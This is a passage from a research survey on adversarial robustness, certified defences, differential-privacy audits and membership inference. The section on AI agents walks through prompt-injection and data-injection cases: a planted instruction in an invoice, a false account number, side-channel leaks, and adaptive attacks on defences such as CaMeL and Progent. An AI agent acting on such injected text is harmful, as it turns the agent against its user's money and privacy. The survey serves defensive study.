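leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for the noise in the labels. About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ labels, but the constant is then at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. To keep it small, a network needs about $n \times d$ parameters.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, which are not extremely large.
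- The data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all of the data.
- The labels are partly unpredictable, and the network fits them more closely than knowledge of the true pattern alone would allow.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. Under the second assumption, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant over the data, so its chance of matching $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of networks with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to be likely to match the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the bound.

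Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, each stored as roughly 200,000 numbers. They reduced $d$ by about a factor of a hundred because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The formula then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called this estimate highly speculative. The theorem concerns the fit to training data and the straight-line distance between images, whereas the usual tests measure accuracy on new images and limit the change to each pixel.

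The bound also depends heavily on its assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound under a weaker assumption, but only for networks whose parameters do not greatly outnumber the training examples. For larger networks, including those with $n \times d$ parameters, the bound weakens, and Peter constructed data for which a better proof could not restore it. Peter also notes that the known law of this form for arbitrary data of bounded size lacks the factor $d$. Whether robustness needs such enormous networks therefore depends on how photographs are distributed, which nobody has established.

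### Detecting attacks instead

Rejecting an altered image looks easier than classifying it correctly, but Tramèr proved that the two tasks are nearly equivalent. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly classifies an original image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Anyone could then build a classifier that is right about every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original:

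1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of the image for something the detector does accept, and use its answer for that.

The search always finds something, because the original is within $\varepsilon/2$. Whatever it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so the detector's answer for it is correct.

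This classifier would be too slow to use, since it searches an enormous number of images. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and researchers know of no way to gain robustness by spending more computing time on each image. Tramèr therefore argued that a claim about a detector deserves as much suspicion as the classifier claim it implies. For instance, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

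Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned this. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors. Their designers could have suspected a mistake without running a stronger attack. This also suggests that much of the work on detection could not have avoided the difficulty of classification.

### Memorising rare cases

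Privacy has a comparable theoretical obstacle. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, began by observing that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many smaller groups, for instance one species seen from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so in a dataset of $n$ examples, many groups will appear exactly once.

Some of these single examples come from groups that make up about one in $n$ of all images. Such a group is likely to turn up again, so learning the label improves accuracy on new images. Others come from groups so rare that learning the label is practically useless. A learning algorithm cannot tell from one example which kind of group it came from. When the more common groups together make up a large share of the data, the best strategy is to memorise the labels of all these single examples, including the useless ones. The same reasoning applies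 to a mislabelled image if nothing else in the data contradicts its label.

Feldman defined memorisation as the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{label correct} \mid \text{trained with the example}] - \Pr[\text{label correct} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

"Correct" here means matching the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. The likelihood ratio attack exploits a similar difference, so memorising rare cases exposes a model to the attack.

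Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% come from groups that appear only once. An algorithm that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate. For ten equally common classes, that lowest rate is about 15%.

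Differential privacy rules out this kind of memorisation. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, a model trained on an example can be at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely to match its label as a model trained without it. If a model that had never seen an odd picture would match its label 10% of the time, a private model trained on that picture can match it at most 27% of the time. Private models also lose accuracy in practice. Feldman cites private models that reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy.

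The argument still allows for privacy defences if their designers accept lower accuracy. It also depends on the rest of the data giving little help with a rare case, so additional public data could reduce the loss of accuracy. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text have supported Feldman's model, though it is unclear how far the theory of necessary memorisation extends to more typical datasets.

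### How robust the best networks are

If poor testing were the main obstacle, progress should have been fast once researchers agreed on a demanding test. RobustBench publicly ranks defended image classifiers by testing them all with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each of three tests.

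| Test and permitted change per value | Accuracy under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under a weaker attack. The best models have since gained about 30 points, but an attacker can still fool them on a quarter of the images in a dataset that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

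The last two columns overstate how much accuracy models lose by being robust, because many of the robust models use older designs. Without an attack, the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 test were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. In all four tests that Bunzel covered, no robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

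One would expect this persistent gap from the work of Tsipras and colleagues, but the gap does not prove that robust models must lose accuracy. As the best CIFAR-10 models became more robust between 2017 and 2024, their accuracy without an attack also rose, from 87.3% to 93.6%. Since designers could improve robustness and accuracy together, networks so far have evidently been well short of any fundamental limit.

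### A ceiling near 90%

Much of the improvement came from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

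$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. They used the formula to choose a better balance of $N$ and $D$, and trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record.

The formula also implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The paper's best network took somewhat more than $10^{21}$. Extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude is fragile, and the result holds only for one family of networks and one way of training them. Still, it suggests that scaling up existing methods will not solve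 the problem.

Network size alone is not enough for robustness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $n \times d$ is about 150 million. The largest networks in the study had twice that many parameters and were still far from fully robust. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which gives a minimum size for robustness but does not guarantee that a network of that size will be robust.

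To find out why accuracy should stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. Three people classified these images, and each did at least 21% worse than on the originals. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

With help from the human answers and GPT-4's, they judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable. Others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that had turned into another animal, and most people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

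The three people were all members of the research team, so their results are weak evidence for a precise figure. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the study did not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. But the examples do show that the standard used in the usual test is unreasonable in some cases, and that 100% is the wrong target. Those cases explain only part of the shortfall, because the network trailed people by 17 points even on the valid images.

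### Do the limits apply to real images?

The most obvious reply to these theorems is that people can do the task. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs from ten classes. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even when the patterns were half opaque, while most of the networks tested often did much worse, starting at the faintest level. The patterns are easy to see, so the experiment provides little evidence about tiny pixel changes, but it shows that the altered pictures still contained enough information to classify them.

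Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with people, pointing out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. On that account, people are robust partly because they ignore those features, and they lose a few points of accuracy as a result. Human vision shows that high accuracy and robustness can go together, but it doesn't show that current networks can learn both from the data they are trained on.

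Yang and colleagues gave another reply in 2020, arguing that the classes in real image datasets are well separated. If images from different classes are always more than twice the permitted change apart, no altered version of one can coincide with an altered version of another. Some function then classifies them all correctly under every permitted change, with no loss of accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, an altered positive example can look exactly like a natural negative one.

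This is a good objection to treating the accuracy trade-off as unavoidable, but it is much less effective against the other results. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a smooth function fitting all the labels exists for typical data of the kind they study, and their theorem concerns how many parameters it takes to represent one. Schmidt and colleagues likewise assumed that a robust solution exists and asked how many examples a learner needs to find it. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found also complicate the objection. Even if a dataset contains no picture of a deer close to a given picture of a horse, an attacker may be able to make one within the permitted change.

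As critics point out, all the theorems concern simplified data, and none proves that a robust classifier of photographs is unattainable. Schmidt and colleagues considered the simplicity a strength, since a difficulty that appears in an easy task is unsurprising in a harder one. That is a reasonable explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but it doesn't indicate how much data or computing power a robust classifier of real photographs would need.

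Measurements on trained networks avoid this problem. For each class, Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled the set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence was high enough, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The images that such a network classifies as cats with high confidence therefore extend in almost every direction, and nearly any picture has one of them close by.

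Across 18 networks, the ones with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions, and most samples from them looked like noise to a person. Only a few classes, such as dogs, horses and deer, produced recognisable animals in these networks. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions, so the correlation does not show that doing so would make a network robust. The results do show that adversarial training has moved networks closer to human perception, though they remain far from it.

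## The view that only proven guarantees can be trusted

If robust networks are hard to build and a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is secure, a designer may conclude that testing is the wrong basis for trust. On this view, defences supported only by failed attacks will keep breaking, because someone can always find a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call this cycle a "cat-and-mouse game" and turn to formal guarantees to end it. A proof covers every attack within its stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

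The evidence only partly supports this view. Nearly all the broken defences lacked proofs, but adversarial training also lacks one, and its claims have largely held since 2017. The case for proof therefore depends on how much designers can prove and what they must give up to do so.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs about ordinary networks are usually impractical. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), deciding whether any allowed change to an input alters the network's answer is NP-complete for a common type of network. The time an exact method needs can therefore grow very quickly with the size of the network.

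Cohen and colleagues got around this by proving something about a different classifier. They take any existing classifier $f$ and build a "smoothed" classifier $g$, which answers with the class that $f$ chooses most often when random noise $\eta$ is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

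1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate with a guaranteed distance $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, give no guarantee.

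Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the guaranteed distance is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

To see why this works, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on a photograph of a cat, with 90% of the cloud in the region where $f$ answers "cat". An attacker who alters the photograph moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement, 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse. If the attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the share of the cloud still on the cat side is at least

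$$\Phi\left(1.28 - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $1.28\sigma$, or 0.64. The argument assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. It is also the best possible: without knowing more about $f$ than these probabilities, nobody can guarantee a longer distance.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An attacker who changes all of them by the same amount $a$ moves the image by $a\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4a$. A guarantee of 0.64 therefore covers changes of only about 3/255 per value. The usual limit of 8/255 corresponds to a distance of 1.74, and to guarantee that much at the same noise level, $f$ would have to choose the right class for about 99.97% of the noisy copies. (The two limits are different shapes, so neither is simply stricter. A distance of 0.64 also covers a change of 163 levels to a single value, which the usual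 rule forbids.)

More noise increases the guaranteed distance for a given $p$ but makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% to 44% over the same range. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

Later versions use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) retrained the classifier to handle the diffusion model's errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a distance of 1.25. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

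### The best certificates so far

Other methods avoid sampling, which carries a small chance of a false certificate. One is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by ensuring that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the top class then leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change to the input shorter than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the prediction. A margin of 0.9, for example, guarantees the prediction against any change shorter than about 0.64, and calculating this takes only a single run of the network.

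Interval bound propagation is another method, suited to the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every value each unit could take under any allowed change. These ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess builds up over many layers, so designers train networks to keep the ranges narrow.

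*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared four training methods of this kind on equal terms. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the Lipschitz approach to networks with up to two billion parameters. The table gives each paper's best results.

| Test | Limit on the attacker | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
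| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | 2/255 per value | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | 8/255 per value | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz | distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz | distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz | distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz | distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 81.7% applies only to very small changes. A distance of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one brightness level. On ImageNet at a distance of 1, the 2026 network certifies a smaller share of images than randomised smoothing did in 2019. However, smoothing's guarantees have a small chance of being wrong, and Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images.

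Progress at 8/255 has stalled. Kaulen and colleagues found that properly tuned interval training, a method from 2019, did about as well as its successors. They also found that researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, nearly all the results were worse. The proof for each certified image still holds, but the published percentages overstate how many new images could be certified.

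The best adversarially trained network keeps 75% accuracy at 8/255 against the strongest standard attacks. That figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the certified network's 35% is a lower bound, so someone who trusts only proofs would prefer the certified network. But that network classifies only about 51% of images correctly even without an attack. A new attack would have to lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 24 points before the certified network could be more robust. Anyone who thinks such an attack is unlikely has good reason to choose the adversarially trained network.

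The low certified figures don't show that robustness is impossible, because a method that produces wide ranges will fail to certify many images whose classification no attack can change. A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same for nearby inputs, so a network's confident mistake of a cat for a dog can be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes, but a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether a certified answer is wrong.

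None of this carries over easily to language models. They are built on transformers, whose central component, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for image networks.

### What epsilon guarantees

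Differential privacy is better in one respect, because its guarantee applies to every person in the data, including the most exposed. The "name and shame" defence, which passes a test that averages over people while exposing one person completely, could not satisfy that guarantee.

The definition caps an attacker's true positive rate (TPR) in terms of the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

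The definition also applies to the opposite answer, "non-member", with the two datasets exchanged. This gives $1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$, which rearranges to a second limit:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

Whichever limit is lower applies. The table shows the result for a false positive rate of 0.1% and a $\delta$ of 0.00001.

| Epsilon | Largest share of members any attack can find |
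|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The differential privacy guarantee weakens when one person contributes several records, because the epsilons for those records add up. If someone has eight records in the data, an epsilon of 1 per record guarantees only the protection of an epsilon of 8 for all eight together.

An attack can fail even when epsilon is large. The version of DP-SGD that beat five other privacy defences had an epsilon in the thousands, and the evidence for it came entirely from attacks. A method may therefore protect people far better than anyone can prove, though a program can also fall far short of its proven guarantee.

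### Correct proofs and faulty code

Tramèr and five colleagues at Google found a case of the second kind. A new training method called backpropagation clipping had reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed epsilon of 0.21, about thirty times better than the state of the art. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the claim with a privacy audit, which uses the first inequality above in reverse. If an attack achieves certain true and false positive rates, then epsilon must be at least

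$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

They made a suspicious record by mislabelling a handwritten digit and adding a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Then they trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this record. Their attack classified the record as a member of the training set whenever a model's loss on it was below 2.64. It did so for 4,922 of the models trained with the record and 174 of those trained without it. With an epsilon of 0.21 and that false positive rate, no attack should have correctly identified more than about 216 of the models trained with the record.

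Even with a generous allowance for chance, epsilon was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. Training just a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

The fault was in the program. The noise must be proportional to the most that any one record can contribute. The code calculated this limit as if it capped each record's contribution and then divided by the number of records in the batch. But it divided first and capped afterwards, so the true limit was 4,096 times larger than the one it used, and the noise was 4,096 times too weak. The designers accepted the finding and increased the noise. This made the model significantly less accurate, which showed that the apparent breakthrough had come largely from the bug.

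Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a continuing gap between the privacy that software promises and what its code provides. Many audits check only a program's inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to locate a fault in a long chain of components, so the paper proposes a "privacy debugger" that also inspects the program's internals. An audit that finds no violation, like a failed attack on an image classifier, does not prove there is none, because the audit may have used the wrong record. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) also notes that audits can underestimate the true epsilon for some algorithms when they save time by training only one model.

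Certificates for images have failed in the same way. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies answers using Lipschitz constants. They rescaled the parameters of an ordinary MNIST network, which hardly changed its behaviour but made the program wrongly calculate tiny Lipschitz constants. The program reported that the network was correct and provably robust within a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could post such a network online, and anyone who checked it with this program would believe it was robust.

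A second bug made the program certify any answer in which all the classes had equal scores. A third problem was in the design, which used a standard method to estimate how much each layer can stretch distances. The method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the guarantee too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code does what the theorem requires. Such proofs have long taken too much work for most software. Verifying a program can take about ten times the effort of writing it, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. According to Anthropic (October 2026), language models are now making such proofs practical for much more software. Easier proofs could remove much of the risk that a sound theorem comes with faulty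 code, but they cannot make an epsilon of 8 meaningful or raise the share of images that a network can certify.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Guarantees look most promising when they cover an ordinary program rather than the neural network. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or make payments. It also reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in that text to make the model act against its user. Designers can train or prompt the model to ignore such instructions, or filter them out, but these defences depend on learned behaviour and, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, generally provide no hard guarantee.

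Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written websites carried them out. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting anything a visitor had typed, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so something outside the model has to separate them.

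CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, works on this principle. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice in their inbox.

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the invoice, read the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When it needs a value from untrusted text, it asks a second language model, which has no access to tools, to extract it.
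3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, such as a rule that payments may go only to known accounts.

A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the user's mail has no effect, even if CaMeL doesn't recognise it as malicious. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the model that read the invoice cannot add one.

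CaMeL's drawbacks are moderate. Narisetty and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with attacks included, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks against 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much text, making it slower and more expensive to run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Some loss seems unavoidable, though, because an agent can't write the full plan for "do whatever this email asks" before reading the email.

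### What the designs leave open

An attacker who cannot add a step can still change the data that a legitimate step uses. In the invoice example, a false account number would do more damage than any hidden instruction, and only the policy could stop it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this kind of attack. With normal policies, CaMeL let 23.1% of attacks succeed, while the other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0%. With strict policies, CaMeL stopped them all. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the policy, and the paper concedes that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

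The same experiment makes older results hard to interpret. Ordinary hidden instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defence, apparently because its developer had already trained the model to resist them. A near-zero success rate for such attacks is therefore no longer evidence that any particular defence design works.

Narisetty and colleagues complain that designers have tested these systems mostly against fixed lists of attacks, as earlier designers did with defences that later broke. They ran their own adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to beat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one is a classic sign of a weak test. Narisetty and colleagues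 tried a single handwritten attack on one small model, and they acknowledge that a stronger, automatically optimised attack might do better.

An agent can leak private information even when it follows its security rules. For example, an agent's program might fetch a web page only if a private message mentions a merger. The page's owner can then learn about the merger from the visit, even though the agent never sent the message to anyone. CaMeL's designers demonstrated such side channels against their own system. CaMeL runs programs written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of that language, such as the way errors redirect a program, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

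The labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems generally label whatever the user types as trusted, so when a user pastes in a stranger's text, it gets the same trust as the user's own request.

Finally, limiting an agent's actions does not make its answers true. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) has a fixed program decide, from trusted inputs alone, which operation to run and whether any outside action may follow. He proves that untrusted text cannot change either decision, but he offers only measurements of how well the content of the answers is protected. Stripping commands out of untrusted text and marking where each passage came from raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 27% to 94%, and lowered the quality of its answers by about 4%. The share fell to 87% when testers adapted their attacks to the defence. A better attack could lower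 it further, but could not get past the limit on actions unless the program, its labels or its assumptions were wrong.

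## The view that attacks are overstated

Every defence that has held up so far has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or usefulness. Whether a defence is worth its drawback depends on how dangerous the attacks are, and some researchers think attack papers overstate the danger. They argue that these papers can be wrong, because researchers sometimes test attacks as carelessly as others test defences. They also argue that a sound attack may matter little if it needs knowledge, access or computing power that real attackers lack. The best evidence of faulty attack papers comes from membership inference on language models.

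### Attacks that beat no model

To test membership inference, researchers need records that were in the training data and comparable records that were not. If they train the model themselves, they can split one dataset at random. They usually can't do this with a large language model, because a company has already trained it, often on undisclosed text. Many researchers therefore assemble the two groups after the model has been trained. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set from 2023, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. The training data of a model trained between those dates could include the first group but not the second.

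The test goes wrong as follows:

1. The two groups differ in age as well as in membership.
2. Newer pages mention people, products and events that older pages could not.
3. A language model tends to find text about unfamiliar things harder to predict, even if it never trained on any of the pages in the test. An attack that relies on the model's confidence will therefore rank old pages above new ones.
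4. The test counts every old page as a member, so the attack gets credit for detecting membership when it may only have detected age.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used "blind" attacks, which never use the model, to demonstrate the problem. One attack labelled a page a member of the training data if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it found 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, while the best published attack, which used a language model, found 43.2%. Another blind attack, a simple classifier that counts words, found 94.7%.

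They beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined. The table shows the five where they compared the share of members found.

| Test set | False positive rate | Best published attack | Blind attack | What the blind attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in the citations |
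| Scientific papers, two neighbouring months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | Single telltale words |
| LAION-MI, image captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | Short strings of characters |
| Project Gutenberg, old books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | Small differences in formatting |

The researchers who built several of these test sets knew about the problem and had tried to fix it. LAION-MI used foreign captions translated into English as non-members, with captions selected so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But some of the original English captions contained stray Russian letters, which almost never appeared in the translations. The Gutenberg set included only books published between 1850 and 1910, but the website changed the format of its standard preface between the dates when the two groups were collected. Even without the preface, a blind attack on the text of the books found 16.6%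 of members.

These results show that the tests could not distinguish an attack that works from one that doesn't. The published attacks may still have detected some leakage, but the amount is unknown.

### Tests on matched text

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tests five attacks on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The members are texts the models trained on, and the non-members are from the Pile's official test portion, which they did not train on, so both groups come from the same sources and dates. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. No attack reached 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code.

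They then recreated the dating problem on purpose. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the same attack on the same model had an AUC of 0.796.

Duan and colleagues gave two reasons why membership is hard to detect. The first is that developers usually train a language model on each document only about once, among billions of others. The attacks did better on models that had trained on the same text several times. The second is that different documents often share text. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data, so a "non-member" can consist largely of text the model did train on.

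Removing non-members that overlap with the training data creates a new bias. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the best AUC on medical papers rose from 0.559 to 0.792, because the papers they kept were the least like the training data and so the easiest to recognise as non-members.

The Pile's official split was also imperfect, because for some Pythia models the developers had removed duplicates only from the training portion. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a copy of each model saved partway through training. Text processed before that point serves as members, and text processed afterwards serves as non-members. Developers shuffle the text before training, so the two sets are statistically the same. Blind classifiers did no better than guessing on this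 test, and neither did any of six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

A larger comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat more success for attacks. It tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, after matching members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind word counter scored 0.50, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. Much of the attacks' success came from collections of school mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other text. However, *OLMo-Detect* also discarded non-members that overlapped too much with the training data. Duan and colleagues had shown that a similar filter raises attack scores by itself, and a word counter without access to the training data might not detect this effect.

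### A stronger attack and a coin flip

Most of these attacks are weak compared with those used on image classifiers, so their failure could be another case of poor attacks making a model look safe. The strongest attack, LiRA, requires training many extra models for comparison, which takes an enormous amount of compute for language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied LiRA to language models by training more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each.

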